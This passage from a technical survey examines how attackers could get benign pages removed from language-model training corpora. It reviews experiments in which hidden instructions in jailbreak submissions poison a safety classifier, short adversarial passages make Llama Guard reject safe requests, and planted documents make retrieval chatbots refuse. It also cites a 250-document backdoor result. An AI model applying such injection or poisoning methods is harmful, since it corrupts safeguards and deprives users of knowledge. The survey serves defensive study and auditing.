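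The attacker in this experiment could submit jailbreaks but could not change the harmless examples or the labels. Instructions hidden in the submissions made the variant-writing model produce harmless text of the attacker's choice, which the pipeline then labelled unsafe. The training set had 6,000 examples, half harmless conversations and half variants. Each jailbreak yielded about three variants, so 18 poisoned submissions were enough to poison 1% of the set.

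At that rate, the attack could make the classifier flag every harmless multiple-choice question and 90.5% of harmless plain-text questions. The team then targeted five school and university subjects, one at a time. On average, the classifier wrongly flagged 77.8% of questions on the target subject and 4.7% of those on other subjects. The rate was 98% for professional law and 47% for high-school biology. Without poisoning, the rate was close to zero. Targeting econometrics also made the classifier wrongly flag questions in related subjects, such as machine learning.

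The attack also worked on names. In one test, the poisoned classifier flagged 98% of queries that mentioned ChatGPT and 19% of those that mentioned Claude. When the poisoned examples came from a different source than the harmless training data, the figure for Claude rose to 48%. An attacker who used the same source for both would therefore cause fewer false flags on related subjects, which a reviewer might otherwise notice.

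This is the best evidence that a text classifier can learn to reject a subject from a few dozen wrongly labelled examples. It is much weaker evidence that an outsider could do this to a corpus filter, because Rapid Response is designed to take in text from attackers. The random web pages that DCLM and Dolma 3 used as bad examples are far harder for an outsider to influence, as the earlier estimate showed. Smaller collections are easier to corrupt. In the set of about 25,000 tweets that Sap and colleagues studied, 1% is only 250, although the attacker would also need a way to add them with the wrong labels.

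Huang and colleagues tried two defences. A language model that inspected each submission missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Replacing the variant writer with a model trained to ignore hidden instructions cut the false-positive rate for professional law from 98% to 0%. The team used fixed, handwritten templates for the hidden instructions, and they warn that an attacker who adapted to the defence could do better.

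Some corpus builders also let a language model read untrusted text. In the Hindi pipeline, a model rates each web page for educational quality and toxicity. Instructions hidden in a comment could in principle change the rating of the whole page, or corrupt the training examples for a smaller classifier that learns from such ratings. None of these experiments tested such instructions.

### Adding a short passage to someone else's text

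Most commenters couldn't influence a filter's training, but they could add to the text it evaluates. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) tested added text against the safeguards that screen requests to chatbots. Their attacker alters the template that a user's software puts around each request, for example by exploiting a security flaw, so that every request includes an extra passage. A search program looked for passages that were short and not obviously harmful but still made the safeguard reject safe requests.

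The requests were general questions, programming and mathematics problems, and logic and reading exercises. The table shows the percentage of safe requests that each safeguard rejected. With full access, the attacker could use the model's internal parameters, and otherwise could only send requests and read the replies.

| Safeguard | Attacker's access | Passage at the end | Passage at the start | Passage at a random place |
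|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Full | 96.3 | 68.0 | 53.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Full | 97.2 | 92.3 | 79.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Full | 98.8 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Replies only | 85.1 | 86.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Replies only | 52.7 | 28.7 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o | Replies only | 15.5 | 12.7 | 12.0 |

The newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to exploit than the first, which suggests that their developers had paid little attention to the risk of blocking legitimate content by mistake. GPT-4o was much harder to exploit. The three researchers suspect that its stronger reasoning helped, but they did not test this, and all these models are now old.

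Anyone can download a published corpus filter's classifier and run it, so an attacker would have the equivalent of full access. The attack also did not depend on abusive language. When the search had to avoid a list of toxic words, Llama Guard 3 still rejected 97.6% of requests with the passage at the end. Comment moderation may therefore protect a page less than it seems to, since site owners look for abuse. However, many of the passages were meaningless strings of words, which a site owner might delete as spam.

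Other results make the attack look less promising against web pages. It worked best on short requests, such as general questions of under 300 characters, and less well on logic and programming problems, which often ran to more than 1,000. The longest requests tested had about 3,000 characters, while a 1,000-word article has roughly 6,000. The passages also transferred poorly to other filters. Those tuned on Llama Guard 3 made Llama Guard 2 reject 65.8% of requests, the original Llama Guard 27.8% and GPT-4o 0.7%. An attacker would thus need to know which filter a corpus builder would use, because a comment tuned to one filter might have no effect on another.

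Two existing countermeasures, one of which randomly alters the input, reduced the attack's success. But with them in place, the safeguard caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly rejected more than 10% of ordinary ones.

### Documents that make a chatbot refuse

Some chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. If the collection includes open sites such as Wikipedia or Reddit, an outsider can add a document to it. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that a single "blocker" document could make such a system refuse a particular question. The paper's method for producing these documents required repeated queries to the target system, and the documents were easy to detect. It remained an open question whether an unobtrusive document without explicit instructions could do the same.

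Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* that older attacks were becoming less effective. On one set of questions, an attack that relied on explicit instructions made the small model Llama-3-8B refuse 74.8% of the time, but GPT-5.2 only 5.6%. A filter that screens out hidden instructions cut those rates to 12.2% and zero.

Their own method, TabooRAG, uses no instructions. Another language model writes a document that presents the subject of a harmless question as dangerous or legally restricted, and the chatbot's safety training then leads it to refuse. The attacker refines the document on a substitute system and never queries the real target. Across nine models and three sets of questions, TabooRAG's success rate after filtering was on average 67.3% higher than that of the best earlier attacks. This is a relative gain, so an earlier rate of 30%, for example,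 would rise to about 50%.

Li and colleagues attribute the transfer between models to developers training their chatbots to refuse similar things. This may also explain the contrast with the passages tuned on Llama Guard 3, which exploited that model's quirks and had almost no effect on GPT-4o. Text that seems dangerous because of its meaning should transfer better than a string that happens to confuse one classifier. If so, an attacker who knew little about a corpus pipeline would do better with plainly hateful comments than with tuned strings. But toxicity filters agree with each other less than chatbots seem to, as the comparison of profanity-check with fastText showed.

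The finding is most relevant to the harmfulness filters that developers have begun to test on pretraining data. A comment that falsely linked an article's subject to weapons might raise the article's score, because a filter that reads the article and comment together resembles a chatbot that reads a harmless question next to a planted document. However, rating a page differs somewhat from deciding whether to answer a question, and how far one comment could move the score of a long article is unknown.

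### Why a corpus is a different target

SpamBayes and the jailbreak classifier were vulnerable because they kept learning from what attackers sent them. An organisation might retrain its spam filter every week, and Rapid Response retrains its classifier whenever a new jailbreak appears. The published corpus filters learned from fixed collections, and their builders then ran them over billions of pages. An attacker would have to get text into such a collection before training, probably without knowing when that would happen. Once a poisoned classifier is in use, though, no later training corrects it.

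Attacks on training data also need many more rejections. Blocking one competitor's bid or making a chatbot refuse one question can be useful to an attacker, but removing one asthma page from a corpus achieves nothing. By the earlier estimate of at least 19 comments per page for the Dolma 3 filters, removing 500 pages would take at least 9,500 comments. The success rates in these experiments are per message or per question, and even with a high rate, a commenter would still have to post most of those comments. Only corrupting a classifier would avoid this work.

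Victims of the other attacks are also more likely to notice them. A person who expects a bid can check the spam folder or call the sender. A chatbot user sees the refusal immediately, and Zhang, Xiong and Mao advise users who get many failed requests to inspect their software. However, Huang and colleagues point out that a developer is less likely to notice an attack on a narrow subject than on a broad one.

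No one expects a particular page to appear in a pretraining corpus. The asthma article's writer never learns that a filter discarded it, and the corpus builder did not know it existed. The first symptom might be a model that answers questions about asthma badly, months after the filtering, and thin coverage of asthma on the web would explain that equally well. To repair the damage, the developer would have to find the discarded pages, if anyone had kept them, and train the model on them.

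## Estimating how much must be removed before a model is affected

Removing pages harms a model only if it ends up knowing less about their subject or handling their dialect worse. Developers have deliberately removed nearly all the text on some subjects from training data, and their experiments show what a model loses as a result.

### When developers remove a subject on purpose

The most thorough of these experiments is *Deep Ignorance*, which aimed to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Its filter first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from research papers on the subject. Any document with at least two of these terms goes to a classifier, which scores it in chunks and rejects it if a single chunk scores above the threshold. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped everything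 the list caught, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a short final phase on selected text.

The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens and tested them on harmless questions related to biological weapons. In one test, the model saw four answers and chose one. In the other, it saw only the question, and the team counted whichever of the four answers it rated most probable as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on both. The last column shows the average score on four tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

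| Filter | Choosing from four answers (%) | Answers not shown (%) | General tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Term list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Term list, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Term list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they couldn't see the answer choices. When they could, filtering reduced their advantage over guessing by 42–50%. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology.

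The general scores barely moved, even though the filter was crude. On the team's labelled test documents, the term list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. With both stages and a lenient threshold, the filter removed just 0.94% of the main-phase documents, because the classifier cleared almost nine in ten of those the list had caught. The strict version dropped about 35 million documents, most of them probably harmless. Someone who checked only the general scores would not have noticed these false removals or the missing subject.

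The gap largely lasted through the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning mentioned earlier, which used 305 million tokens of text on the missing subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. But the filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, so filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them.

Rathi and Radford (2026) later repeated the approach on medicine, a subject closer to the asthma example. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they removed medical text from an educational web corpus, kept the related biology, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

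When the study's filter removed whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When the filter removed only the medical tokens, the model did about as well as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth. A stranger's comment could at most get the whole document removed, which has the weaker effect. Both effects grew with model size, but the largest model in the study is tiny by current standards.

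In both studies, the developer's own filter examined every document. By the earlier estimates, comments could reach only a few percent of a typical corpus, so these results show the most denial of data could do, not its likely effect.

### Filtering with no subject in mind

A filter can remove far more text than this and do less damage to any one subject. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on a version of C4 made without its word list and filtered at various strengths. For toxicity, they removed every document that Perspective scored above a threshold. For quality, they used a classifier from Google's PaLM model that gives the worst text a score near 1, so a lower threshold is again stricter. They compared how well each model answered questions with the performance of a model trained on the unfiltered text.

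| Filter and threshold | Text left (%) | Change on all questions (%) | Change on biomedical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 0.95 | 98 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Toxicity, 0.9 | 95 | −0.7 | −3.0 |
| Toxicity, 0.7 | 86 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Toxicity, 0.5 | 76 | −2.0 | −3.3 |
| Toxicity, 0.3 | 61 | −2.7 | −2.5 |
| Quality, 0.975 | 91 | +2.5 | +6.1 |
| Quality, 0.95 | 84 | +1.0 | +3.7 |
| Quality, 0.9 | 73 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
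| Quality, 0.7 | 46 | +0.7 | +1.7 |

The strictest toxicity filter removed 39% of the text and lowered performance by 2.7% on average, though part of that drop may come from having less data. The strictest quality filter removed more than half the text, and the model still did slightly better than one trained on unfiltered text. Biomedical scores fell about as much when 5% of the text was removed as when 24% was. This might mean that the most toxic-looking documents include useful medical text, but differences of this size could also be due to chance.

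The same researchers removed entire sources from the Pile, an open collection of 22 kinds of text. Removing its medical research papers, 15% of the text, lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%, and removing Common Crawl, 27% of the text, lowered them by 4.6%. Removing the academic papers did not hurt scores on academic questions, and the researchers suspect that the web and book collections already covered most of the necessary material. A model can evidently lose its most specialised source on a subject and keep much of its ability there, because other kinds of text also cover it.

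The share of the corpus that a filter removes is a poor measure of the damage to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, removing about 8% of the corpus wiped out the model's knowledge of a subject because that 8% included nearly everything on it.

### Dialects and identity terms

For dialects, the evidence is older and less direct. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that methods for making language models less toxic also made them write worse text when the prompt was in African American English or mentioned a minority identity. They traced these failures to misleading patterns in the toxicity data, like those Sap and colleagues had found. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, also found that a toxicity classifier's bias carried over to the language model, and warned that automatic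 toxicity scores differ from what people perceive as toxic.

These results are evidence that a biased classifier can lead to a model that serves some speakers badly. They are weaker evidence about the effect of removing text from the training data, because many detoxification methods steer the model away from whatever the classifier flags, which is a stronger intervention than leaving pages out. Both studies are also from 2021, so they tested older models.

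Later research also found side effects from filtering for toxicity, but different ones. *Deep Ignorance* cites two 2025 studies, by Maini et al. and Li et al., in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers, even after safety training. The *Deep Ignorance* team found the same weakness in one of Maini et al.'s filtered models when they filled the prompt with examples of harmful answers. They suggest that filtering works well for keeping out precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but poorly for preventing general habits such as rudeness.

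Skill in a language or dialect may be hard to remove for a similar reason, because a model can learn it from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from occasional snippets in English documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested this more carefully with short children's stories in English and Spanish, filtering out the Spanish stories but deliberately letting some through. The model's Spanish improved quickly when the filter missed even a small share. If half of the dataset's 1.2 billion tokens were Spanish, a filter that missed 1% of them would leave 6 million.

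AAE shares most of its vocabulary and grammar with the rest of the corpus, so a model could learn much of the dialect from other text. Removing half of the AAE pages would probably not stop a model from understanding it. The model might write AAE less convincingly or know less about the things its speakers discuss, but no published curve relates the amount of AAE text to either outcome.

### Inserting 250 documents, or removing nearly all of them

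The earlier figure of about 250 documents for planting a backdoor comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents made the model produce gibberish after the phrase, but 100 did not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

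The number of poisoned documents a backdoor needs probably stays constant as the corpus grows because the trigger phrase hardly occurs anywhere else, so no other text teaches the model a different continuation. By contrast, denial of data must remove more pages when the subject is covered more widely. A developer who builds a corpus ten times larger from the same web may well collect more pages on the subject, which would make denial harder but would not protect against a backdoor.

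The 250-document result is another reason to think denial is difficult. If a model can learn a behaviour from a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions, it may also learn a good deal from the few hundred pages that an attacker fails to remove. However, answering questions is harder to learn than producing gibberish, and how well a model learns it depends on the number of documents over a much wider range.

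### How accuracy depends on the number of documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant training documents. They counted documents that mentioned both the question's main subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

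That is a gain of 30 points over three tenfold steps, or roughly 10 points for each. If the same trend held in reverse, a fall from *N* documents to *M* would cost

loss ≈ 10 × log₁₀(*N*/*M*) points

Losing half of the documents would cause a 3-point drop, losing 90% a 10-point drop, and losing 99% a 20-point drop. By this estimate, halving the documents on a subject, as in the earlier asthma example, is a mild attack.

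The formula is only a rough guide. It compares common facts with rare ones, and rare facts could be harder for other reasons. Kandpal and colleagues checked for this by testing people who could read the background text, and those people did best on the questions with the fewest documents. The document count is also imprecise. In a sample of 300, a third of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

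A retraining experiment gives better evidence that the documents themselves matter. The team took 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every matching document from C4, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Compared with a model trained on all of C4, the new model did much worse on questions that had many matching documents before the deletion. It did only slightly worse on questions that had few, because the original model could rarely answer them either.

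This limits what an attacker can gain. Removing a subject with very few pages takes little effort, but a model would have learned little about it anyway. Subjects that models know well have many pages, which take a lot of effort to remove. Denial of data would presumably benefit an attacker most somewhere between the two. The experiment deleted all the documents for each question, so it does not show the effect of deleting only some of them.

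### A subject with 500 pages and one with 500,000

Two hypothetical cases show how much this depends on coverage. The first is asthma care in one small community, covered by 500 pages that a corpus would keep, spread evenly over 20 sites. Most of the sites are blogs and forums, and 80% of the pages accept comments. The second is asthma in general, covered by 500,000 pages, of which 3.4% accept comments. Graf and colleagues found that rate across the web.

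Both estimates assume that 72% of comments survive extraction and that every surviving comment removes its page, which greatly overstates what the attacker could achieve. They also assume that every fact about the subject loses the same share of its pages. The number of comments is based on an attacker who posts on every suitable page without knowing which ones the corpus would otherwise keep.

| | 500 pages on 20 sites | 500,000 pages |
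|---|---|---|
| Most pages that comments could remove | 288 | About 12,200 |
| Share of the subject's pages | 58% | 2.4% |
| Comments needed | About 5,600 | About 236,000 |
| Estimated loss of accuracy | 3.7 points | 0.1 points |
| Pages to remove for a loss of 10 points | 450 | 450,000 |

For the small subject, comments could not cause a loss of 10 points, because that would take removing 450 pages and they could remove at most 288. If only half of the comments worked, they would remove 144 pages and the loss would be about 1.5 points. The model would also know little about the community before the attack. If each fact appeared on a tenth of the pages, about 50 documents would contain it, and by the BLOOM trend the model would answer about 32% of questions correctly before the attack and 28% after all 288 pages were removed.

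In practice, the loss would be uneven. Suppose a local clinic's opening hours appear on only three pages. If 58% of pages are removed at random, the chance of losing all three is 0.58³, or about one in five. But the model probably wouldn't have learned the hours from three pages anyway.

How a subject's pages are spread across sites matters as much as how many pages there are. If 20 sites each held 25 pages, someone would have to get 18 of the sites onto an address blocklist to cause a loss of 10 points. If one forum held 300 of the 500 pages, a single wrong blocklist entry would remove 60% of the subject and cause a loss of about 4 points, slightly more than the best possible comment campaign could. To find fragile subjects, a reviewer could start by counting how many sites supply most of each subject's pages.

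The attack has almost no effect on the large subject. Even if 80% of the 500,000 pages accepted comments, the attacker would need about 5.6 million comments to cause the same 3.7-point loss. But the large subject contains many small ones, and the first set of numbers would apply to an attacker who targeted only one of them.

### Copies, earlier crawls and unfiltered sources

The estimates assume that each page is the only copy of its text, but web articles often exist in several copies, and a crawler may visit the same page many times. An attacker who spoils one copy may leave a clean one. Whether the clean copy reaches the corpus depends on the order of the data-processing steps.

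If the filter runs before deduplication, it drops the copy with the abusive comment and a clean copy survives. If deduplication runs first and keeps the copy with the comment, the filter can then remove the last remaining version. The Dolma 3 pipeline applies hand-written rules and an English check before deduplication, and selects by quality afterward. Its deduplication keeps the most recently crawled copy, which is the one most likely to carry a new comment. These effects are inferred from the published order of the steps, and nobody has tested them. A comment that changes the page enough might also keep deduplication from matching the copies.

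A crawl from before the attack can supply clean versions of pages that existed then, but not treatment guidelines published since. Longpre and colleagues found that models did worse on questions from years further from their training data, and that fine-tuning on text from the right year did not fully correct this.

Unfiltered collections, such as Wikipedia in Dolma 3, give some protection, but adding more corpora probably helps little. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to the same trivia questions in five corpora. Ranking the questions by document count gave a similar order in each corpus, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A subject with few documents in one corpus usually has few in the others, partly because builders draw on much of the same web data.

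### Recovering the subject after training

Many users would never notice a moderate loss, because their chatbot can search the web. The open-book result in *Deep Ignorance* supports this, as does an experiment in which Kandpal and colleagues gave models three Wikipedia paragraphs that a simple search program had found for each question. The models did better at every document count, and especially on rare facts. The search program was slightly worse at finding paragraphs about rare facts, so search narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Search also depends on the pages staying online, and it doesn't help someone who runs an open-weight model offline. A few retrieved pages probably wouldn't improve how a model writes a dialect.

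A model needs more fine-tuning to learn a subject that was filtered out of its training data than to relearn one that was suppressed after training. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia without its biology articles, then fine-tuned it on biology. It needed 85 million tokens to predict biology text as well as a model trained on all the articles, and 92 million when the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. A model that had learned biology and then been through "unlearning", a treatment meant to suppress the knowledge, needed only 13 million.

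That makes denial of data harder to repair than the suppression methods developers apply after training. But these experiments removed nearly everything on a broad field, and a partial loss should be easier to repair because the surviving pages give the model a start. Benign text is also easier to replace, since ordinary pages about asthma, for example, are free. *Deep Ignorance* predicts that the cost of good data will hold back anyone trying to restore knowledge about weapons, and reports that the data and tests used in the study cost more than $200,000 to create.

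## Detecting a targeted loss and making it harder to cause

The best time to check for a targeted loss is between filtering and training, because a missing subject is hard to restore after training. This check requires a record of what the filters discarded.

### Keeping a record of removals

Developers publish few details about what their filters remove. *Olmo 3* gives removal totals for each step. For example, filtering by web address dropped about 2.3 billion of the 252.6 billion documents, and the step that edits individual lines dropped 7.1 billion. Someone could use totals like these to spot a broken rule, but not to notice that a subject was missing. The developers of Salamandra, a family of open multilingual models, released their filtering software but did not keep the raw data, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025).

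A useful record would list each removed page's address, crawl date, filter score and topic label, along with the rule and the passage that led to its removal. The topic label should be based on the article alone. If the topic classifier also used the comments, an abusive comment might change the page's label, and the loss would be counted under the wrong topic.

For a small corpus, the text is cheap to keep. C4's English pages take up 2.3 terabytes before the main filters and 305 gigabytes after them, and Dodge and colleagues put the cost of rebuilding the corpus from the original scripts at thousands of dollars. Dolma 3 started with about 230 times as many documents. At that scale, a team could keep only the record and fetch pages from Common Crawl when it needs them. But a developer may not be able to get pages from third-party providers a second time, and part of Beam's web data came from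 such providers, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

### How many pages a comparison needs

The audits described earlier compare different groups within one crawl, whereas an attack would appear as a change over time. A reviewer should therefore compare a group's retention rate in successive crawls, using the same filter for both. The number of pages needed from each crawl is approximately

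*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the retention rates before and after the fall. The value of *z*₁ depends on how often the reviewer will accept a false alarm, and is 1.96 for 5% of comparisons. The value of *z*₂ depends on the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a real fall, and is 0.84 for 80%. For a fall from 30% to 24%, the formula gives

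7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1824) / 0.0036 ≈ 855

A reviewer who tests 1,000 topics at the 5% level should expect about 50 false alarms per crawl. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 1,000, which raises *z*₁ to about 4.06 and the sample to about 2,600 pages per topic. That makes 2.6 million pages per crawl, or roughly one in 100,000 of the documents Dolma 3 started with. A random sample of that size would probably contain no pages on a subject with only 10,000 pages, so the reviewer has to sample each topic separately.

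Testing one filtering step at a time can reveal a loss with far fewer pages. Suppose the toxicity filter runs last and normally keeps 95% of the pages that reach it. If comments make it reject a fifth of the pages it would have kept, the overall keep rate falls from 30% to 24%, but the filter's own rate falls from 95% to 76%. Detecting the drop in the filter's own rate takes about 50 pages that reach the filter, or about 160 crawled pages, compared with 855 for the drop in the overall rate. The reviewer would have to repeat the test at every step, since the loss could occur at any of them.

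The reviewer can also use a smaller sample if the same pages appear in both crawls, because each page can be compared with itself. Suppose 14% of them change outcome, with 10% going from kept to removed and 4% from removed to kept. The share kept again falls by six points, but about 300 pages are enough to detect it.

The reviewer also needs a larger sample because the filter tends to keep or discard pages from the same site together. If the sample has 20 pages per site and the correlation between outcomes on the same site is 0.1, the reviewer needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many pages, or about 2,500.

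Wrong labels make a targeted loss look smaller. Suppose that, as the C4 judgments collected by Deas and colleagues suggest, only about 42% of the pages labelled as AAE are genuine. If an attack affected only the genuine pages, a six-point fall among them would appear as a 2.5-point fall across all the labelled pages. Detecting that takes about 5,100 pages, six times as many as with perfect labels.

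An attacker could also stay below the limit by causing a small loss in every crawl. Comparing each crawl with both the previous one and a fixed older one would catch the accumulated loss.

### Telling an attack from other causes

A fall in retention can also come from a change to the filter or from ordinary changes on the web. The removed pages usually contain some evidence of the cause.

| Evidence | Attack through comments | Biased filter | Ordinary change on the web |
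|---|---|---|---|
| Where the flagged text is | In the comments | Mostly in the article | Either |
| Wording of the flagged text | Similar on unrelated sites | Varied | Usually varied, except for spam |
| Start of the loss | Sudden, with no change to the filter | Present from the start, or begins with a new filter version | Often gradual, or follows a news event |
| Earlier copies of the same pages | Pass the filter | Fail the filter | May pass |

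The reviewer can run the old and new filter versions on both crawls to tell whether the filter or the pages changed. If the new version also removes more of the old pages, the filter caused the loss, and the reason could be ordinary tuning, a wrong blocklist entry or a corrupted classifier. If both versions remove more of the new pages, the pages have changed. The reviewer can then rescore the removed pages without their comments. If most of them now pass, the comments caused the loss.

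None of these signs proves intent. Spammers also post the same text on many sites, but spam usually affects many subjects at once, so it helps to check whether comparable subjects lost pages in the same crawl. Ordinary harassment of a community can produce every sign in the second column. Repeated wording is the easiest sign for an attacker to avoid, since a language model can vary the comments.

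### Scoring the article and its comments separately

Current filters mostly treat an article and its comments as one text, so Graf and colleagues propose extraction software that recognises comments. The developer could then remove the comments or filter them separately. In the running example, the asthma article would score 0.05 and the comment 0.95, so the filter would drop the comment and keep the article, whatever the article's length. Separating the two would work even with a rule that rejects any text containing a listed word.

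Nobody appears to have tested this on a corpus, but recognising most comments looks feasible because most pages with comments run on WordPress. The extraction software would miss comments on unusual sites, and a team that starts from plain text can't use it because it needs the original HTML.

Removing every comment is simpler but loses useful text, such as patients' replies to the asthma article and much everyday writing in dialect. Filtering comments separately keeps most of that text, but a classifier will make more mistakes on a 10-word comment because it has so little text to judge. On a forum, the equivalent is to score each post separately.

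The team's two other proposals could make denial of data easier. One is to flag or down-weight pages that accept comments without an account. The other is to compare snapshots of a page from successive crawls and treat the page as riskier if new user-submitted text has appeared. Both make sense against poisoning, but if a pipeline dropped the risky pages, a polite comment would be enough to get an article removed. Developers should respond to a flag by discarding the new text or inspecting the page.

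Site owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast visitors can post, or using moderation tools that detect repetitive comments. Many sites share the same software, so changing its default settings could have a large effect, but corpus builders don't control those settings.

### Cutting passages instead of pages

Some pipelines already favor deleting lines over dropping whole documents. *FLUX* describes this as its guiding principle, and its cleaner deletes lines that match eleven kinds of boilerplate. But a later rule rejects any page that lost more than 5% of its tokens this way. If a similar pipeline cut abusive comments and kept this rule, a comment of about 53 words could remove a 1,000-word article. Counting only deletions from the main text toward the 5% would avoid this. Dolma 3 similarly drops documents that line editing has left almost empty, but a comment could hardly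 trigger that rule on a long article.

Cutting lines can also improve a model. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label the lines of sample web pages, then trained a smaller classifier on the labels to clean a FineWeb subset. Small models trained on the cleaned text scored higher on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, with up to 25% less data. The researchers had not yet compared this filtering with deleting text at random.

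Filters can act on single tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford tested two such methods, *loss masking* and *removal*. In loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. They trained models of 521 million parameters with 3% to 50% of tokens filtered. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

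The token classifier had 224 million parameters, so it takes far more compute to run than fastText, though still a small fraction of the compute for training a language model. It worked almost as well when trained on labels for whole sentences or documents. That matters for toxicity because existing datasets label whole posts. It is unknown whether the method works as well for abuse, since the meaning of a rude word depends heavily on its context.

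A later comparison is less favourable to token filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of four sizes to know little about medicine, with both kinds of filter as baselines. The table shows how much worse the filtered models were than an unfiltered model at predicting correct answers, and how much medical text they needed to match it on medical articles.

| Parameters (millions) | Filter | Extra loss on medicine | Extra loss on biology | Tokens needed to catch up (millions) |
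|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | Document | 1.39 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 113 | Token | 2.39 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 224 | Document | 1.24 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 224 | Token | 2.47 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 521 | Document | 1.37 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 521 | Token | 2.61 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 1,030 | Document | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 1,030 | Token | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 |

Token filtering removed more medical ability but also hurt biology more. The ratio between the two losses was nearly the same for both filters at every size, so token filtering showed no clear advantage in precision. This result doesn't refute Rathi and Radford, because the two filters were not equally strong. Glarou and Jaggi set the token filter's strength to match a third method's effect on general text.

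Token filtering defends against denial of data through abusive comments, because it removes only the comment's tokens and keeps the article. But if someone has corrupted the classifier so that it flags a whole subject, a token filter removes that subject more thoroughly than a document filter would, and the gap takes more text to repair. The classifier therefore needs separate checks.

The third method uses the removed text as a negative example. Every 50 training steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. The largest model then needed about 20 times as much medical text to catch up as it did after document filtering alone. They warn that a false removal in this set would train the model against benign content, though they didn't measure the effect. Their set included only the highest-scoring documents, which held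 5% of the corpus's tokens, while the filter removed 20%. A page that a comment had pushed just over the filter's threshold would not have been in the set. Developers who reuse discards this way should likewise include only documents that score well above the threshold.

Shilov and colleagues keep flagged text in training but let it change only a small reserved part of the model, which the developer can later switch off. Their method, selective gradient masking, handled text that the labels had missed better than filtering did, and it slowed training by 6%. It might also help with wrongly flagged text, though the experiments did not test this. A developer could test the model with the reserved part on and off, and leave it on if switching it off erased ordinary knowledge of asthma.

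### Labelling or rewriting flagged text

Developers can also mark flagged text instead of deleting it. RedPajama-v2 attaches quality signals to its pages and lets users choose their own filters, so they can change a threshold without collecting the pages again.

In *conditional training*, the developer puts a tag in front of flagged text, and the model learns to associate the tag with that kind of writing. The developer later prompts the model with the tag for acceptable text. A wrongly tagged asthma page would still teach the model its facts, but the model might recall them less readily when prompted with the acceptable-text tag. PaLM 2's toxicity tokens use the same idea.

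Arnett and colleagues designed a more elaborate treatment for historical books and newspapers. They give each text a separate score from 0 to 3 for racial, gender, religious and ability-based bias and for violence, then add the scores.

- A text with a total of up to 3 goes into the corpus unchanged, unless all three points come from one category.
- A text with a total of 4 to 6, or with a single score of 3 and nothing else, goes in with a content warning.
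- A text with a total of 7 or more goes to a language model for rewriting.

Llama 3.1, a language model, writes the warning, which explains why the text may be harmful. The prompt omits the category that caused the flag and includes the option to answer that the text is not toxic. The rewriting prompt also lets the model return a harmless text unchanged. Both steps therefore recheck the classifier's decision. Under these rules, if a comment under the asthma article were hostile to disabled people, the page would probably get a warning rather than be removed.

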